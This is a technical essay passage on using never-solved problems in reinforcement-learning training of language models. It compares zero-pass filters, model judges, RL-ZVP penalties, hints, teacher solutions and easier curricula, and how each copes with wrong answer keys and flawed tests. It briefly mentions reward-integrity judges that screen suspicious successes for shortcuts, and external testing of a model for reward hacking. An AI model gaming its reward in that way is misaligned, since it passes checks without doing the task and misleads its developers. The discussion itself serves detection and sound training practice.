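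One is the answer key. Earlier in the pipeline, three models each extracted the final answer from the published solution, and the developers kept the problem if at least two agreed. This catches copying errors but not mistakes in the solution itself, though a later review by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and human experts may have found some. If a wrong key caused the 72 failures, the recovery step as described would return the problem to the collection because its question is clear and complete.

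The other gap is the rule-based verifier, which can miss correct answers because physics answers are often formulas that can be written in many equivalent ways. The developers have a model judge to catch these answers, but they used only the rules to measure pass rates and to train. Some of the zero pass rates may therefore be false negatives, which a clearer problem statement wouldn't fix.

It is also hard to know how well the rewriting works, because the developers describe no second round of rollouts on the rewritten problems. In SWE-Gym, fewer than a third of the attempted repairs passed a second audit.

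The developers also don't report how many problems they recovered, or how many of the 8,033 in the collection had a pass rate of zero. Never-solved problems enter training only in the last of three stages, after the model has trained on easier ones. For the larger of the two models, the group size also doubles to 16 at that stage. This seems a sensible way to use these problems, particularly because the pass rates came from the 30-billion-parameter model, and the 235-billion-parameter model may solve some that the smaller one couldn't.

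The larger model's average score on 13 olympiad exams rose from 33.9 before training to 39.3 after. That gain comes from the whole training recipe. The developers compared training with and without increasing difficulty, but they did not test the effect of the recovered problems separately.

### A judge for failures and a judge for successes

*Beam Model Technical Report*, on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes two checks. Task-health judges examine groups with no successes for faulty items, and reward-integrity judges examine suspicious successes for shortcuts.

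People could not do this work at Reflection's scale, because training generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 per second. Judging only some groups also takes much less compute than judging all of them.

This division handles items between the two cases poorly. The pandas item, whose hidden test requires a sentence the task never mentions, passes in two of eight attempts. Neither kind of judge would have a reason to examine it, because the group has some successes and the two passing patches look legitimate. In the SWE-Gym runs, items like this one supplied nearly all of the gradient that came from flawed tests. Judges that start from groups with no successes and from suspicious passes would miss most of these items unless something else triggered a review.

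The report's main measurements cover the whole system. Capabilities kept improving as Reflection added training compute, with no sign of a plateau, and the security company Gray Swan tested the finished model for reward hacking. Neither result can show how often the judges are right or what they add to a plain pass-rate filter. Measuring that would require the judges' verdicts on human-labeled items, or a training run without the judges.

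### Learning from groups that all fail

Some researchers object to discarding never-solved items at all. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a method called RL-ZVP, which trains on groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail. It leaves other groups to GRPO. If all rollouts fail, token t in rollout i gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = -\alpha\left(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\right)$$

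Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction at a token, which is high when several continuations are likely and near zero when one is almost certain. The maximum is over all tokens in the rollout, and α is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. If the highest entropy in a failed rollout is 3, a token with zero entropy gets an advantage of −0.3 and the token with the highest entropy gets 0. Le and colleagues penalize high-entropy tokens less because reasoning often branches there, and they want the model to keep exploring at those points. If all rollouts pass, the advantage is αH, so the tokens with the highest entropy get the largest advantage.

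They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH and an 8-billion-parameter one on DAPO's math collection. The scores are averages over six math benchmarks.

| Method | Rollouts compared with GRPO (1.7B, 8B) | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1, 1 | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, with as many updates as GRPO | 2.5, 5.3 | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 1, 1 | 33.9% | 55.1% |

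A gain of five points on the larger model without extra rollouts is substantial. But RL-ZVP also learns from groups in which every attempt passes, which are unrelated to never-solved items. Le and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the smaller model, averaging scores over three of the benchmarks. GRPO scored 46.8%. Adding only the penalties for all-fail groups raised this to 47.3%, adding only the rewards for all-pass groups raised it to 47.8%, and adding both raised it to 49.9%. The penalties add about half a point on their own and 2.1 points when the rewards are already in place. They may matter more for the larger model, which at first solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch, but there is no such breakdown for it.

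*Beyond Entropy* (2026) proposes a different signal for groups whose advantages would all be zero, an estimate of how likely each token is to be correct. When training used only these groups, the method outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This comparison also mixes all-pass and all-fail groups.

### Penalizing the right answer

Suppose a problem's true answer is 24, its answer key mistakenly lists 42, and all eight rollouts correctly reach 24. This group gives GRPO no learning signal. RL-ZVP lowers the probability of all eight correct solutions, with the largest penalties on the tokens where the model was most certain. This repeats each time the problem is sampled, and no rollout gets a positive advantage to offset the penalties until one matches 42.

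In SWE-Gym training, the Moto item whose tests require a change to a second function came up in five groups. In four of them, all eight rollouts failed, though at least 23 of those 32 rollouts had made the change the issue described. Under GRPO, none of the 32 affected the model, but RL-ZVP would have penalized them all. Among the other flawed items that the base model had never solved, few groups affected the model in those runs, but nearly all would have with RL-ZVP.

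LENS, another method for all-fail groups, makes the problem worse. According to *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), LENS penalizes a wrong answer more heavily when the model is more confident in it. This makes sense when the key is right, because confident mistakes need the strongest correction. But confident agreement on an answer that differs from the key is also the best sign that the key is wrong, and Mistral discards items for that reason. On the item with the key of 42, LENS would apply its largest penalty, while Mistral's check would remove the item if it had at least one pass and so reached the check.

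Le and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the answer keys in their main experiments, though they mention ambiguous feedback as an open challenge. Their two collections are fairly clean, so a few bad penalties may have had little effect among thousands of good ones. I expect a different result on a collection like SWE-Gym, where about three quarters of the never-solved items have faulty tests.

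Experiments with faulty verifiers suggest that the damage might be limited. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained recovered from consistent false negatives because they could find other correct solutions that the verifier accepted. But here every correct solution to the item fails, so the model can learn that the penalized steps were sound only from other items.

### Hints and teacher solutions

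Developers can also use a never-solved item by helping the model solve it. They can put a hint or part of a solution in the prompt, or train the model to imitate a full solution from a stronger model.

Help in the prompt can greatly raise pass rates. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, a small model could solve most of the problems it had never solved before once a teacher guided it. This gain occurred with the guidance present, so it doesn't measure how much the model can do alone afterwards.

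*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, which favors putting the teacher in the prompt, compares several alternatives that leave the prompt unchanged. One of them, ReLIFT, alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on teacher solutions to the hardest questions. Another, RL-ZVP, penalizes failures and needs no teacher. Before training, a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 25.2 on text tasks, 41.0 on images and 48.3 on video. ReLIFT raised these scores to 28.1, 46.9 and 49.6, and RL-ZVP raised them to 29.0, 45.8 and 50.7. With the 2-billion-parameter model, ReLIFT was again ahead on images and behind on text and video. So using a teacher's solutions didn't clearly beat penalizing failures, at least for models this small.

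With a wrong key, a hint can do more harm than a penalty. Suppose a developer takes the hint from the faulty reference solution, and it leads four of eight rollouts to the key's wrong answer, 42, while the other four reach the correct answer, 24. Each rollout that follows the hint gets an advantage of +1.00, and each correct one gets −1.00. The item contributed nothing without the hint, but now its pass rate is 50%, where a group has the most influence and every pass-rate filter will keep the item.

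Teacher solutions carry a similar risk if they are selected using the key. RSTG, another method in the comparison, fine-tunes the student on the teacher's correct solutions. If "correct" means matching the key, RSTG can only use solutions to this problem that reach 42. But RSTG also trains the student to imitate the teacher on all-fail groups. If that part doesn't use the key, a good teacher would teach 24 and the faulty key would do no harm. A hint based on the teacher's own work, produced without the reference solution, should be safer for the same reason.

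### Easier versions of the same task

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried a simpler remedy. In their task, a graph has a central node with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and the model has to give the path from the center to a particular endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never got it right, so training had nothing to reinforce.

None of the four training methods tested, including one that rewards progress at intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts, produced a model that solved even one test graph. The step-by-step rewards failed because they estimate a step's value by how often rollouts succeed after it, and no rollouts succeeded. Even a helper model that could often solve the task didn't fix this.

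The model did learn the task when half of the training items were smaller graphs with five branches of length five, with no other change to training. The choice of easier items mattered. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When their branches had length two, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Both methods earned full reward on the easy graphs and none on the hard ones. In a short summary of the work, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in all the easier versions available to avoid having to find the right difficulty, but they caution that they tried only one type of task.

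A model trained only on the graphs with five branches solved about 65% of the hard ones, so it didn't need hard items in its training set to learn to solve most of them. If this holds elsewhere, a developer can drop the items a model never solves, train it on easier ones, measure the pass rates again and bring back the items it now solves.

This approach keeps most of the protection of a zero-pass filter. If the key is wrong, a better model will reach the true answer more often, but it will be marked wrong every time and still produce no gradient. The protection could fail if the easier versions are generated from the faulty item and copy its mistake, or if they teach the model a guessing habit that happens to match the wrong key. Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments provide no evidence on this, because they use an existing task whose graphs software can generate and deal with difficulty rather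 than wrong keys.

But easier versions don't always help. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write similar problems and subproblems for the MATH problems their models couldn't learn, but these did almost nothing to help the models solve the originals. A larger graph requires the same search as a smaller one, only longer, while two competition problems on the same subject may have much less in common.

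### What each check costs and misses

The main kinds of check remove different items, assuming each works as intended.

| Item | Zero-pass filter | Eight guesses | Review of the statement | Blind human solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but very hard | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, if the person succeeds |
| Missing figure or value | Drops | Keeps | Repairs or drops | Drops |
| Wrong key that no rollout matches | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
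| Wrong key that a model often guesses | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops |

Repeated sampling is easy to automate, but the compute it needs rises quickly for hard items. If *P1-VL* ran 72 rollouts on each of its 8,033 problems, it ran about 578,000 in total. With 72 attempts, a sound problem with a 5% chance of a pass per attempt has only a 2.5% chance of getting no pass, but at a 1% chance per attempt, that figure rises to 48%. Reducing the 48% to 5% would take about 300 attempts per problem. More attempts also can't show whether a pass was legitimate.

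A model judge can be much cheaper. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per item, a tiny fraction of what large developers are estimated to spend on training compute per task. A model judge's errors are harder to quantify. When the Qwen Team's judge approved an item's tests, human annotators disagreed in about a quarter of cases.

How much those errors matter depends on how the approved items are used in training. Suppose 74 of 100 never-solved items are faulty, as in SWE-Gym, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of both the sound and the faulty items. It would approve about 23 of the 26 sound items and 7 of the 74 faulty ones. With GRPO, this is a clear improvement on dropping all 100, because the 7 faulty items will rarely produce a gradient. With RL-ZVP or hints, the model would learn from the faulty items too, and they make up almost a quarter of those approved.

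A blind human solve gives the strongest evidence that an item is sound, particularly if the person's answer matches the key. It is also the slowest check, and difficult items need an expert, which could add considerably to their price. A failed solve is only weak evidence that an item is flawed, because even a gold medalist at the International Physics Olympiad may fail a sound problem. In 2025, a contestant could win gold there with 19.7 points out of 30.
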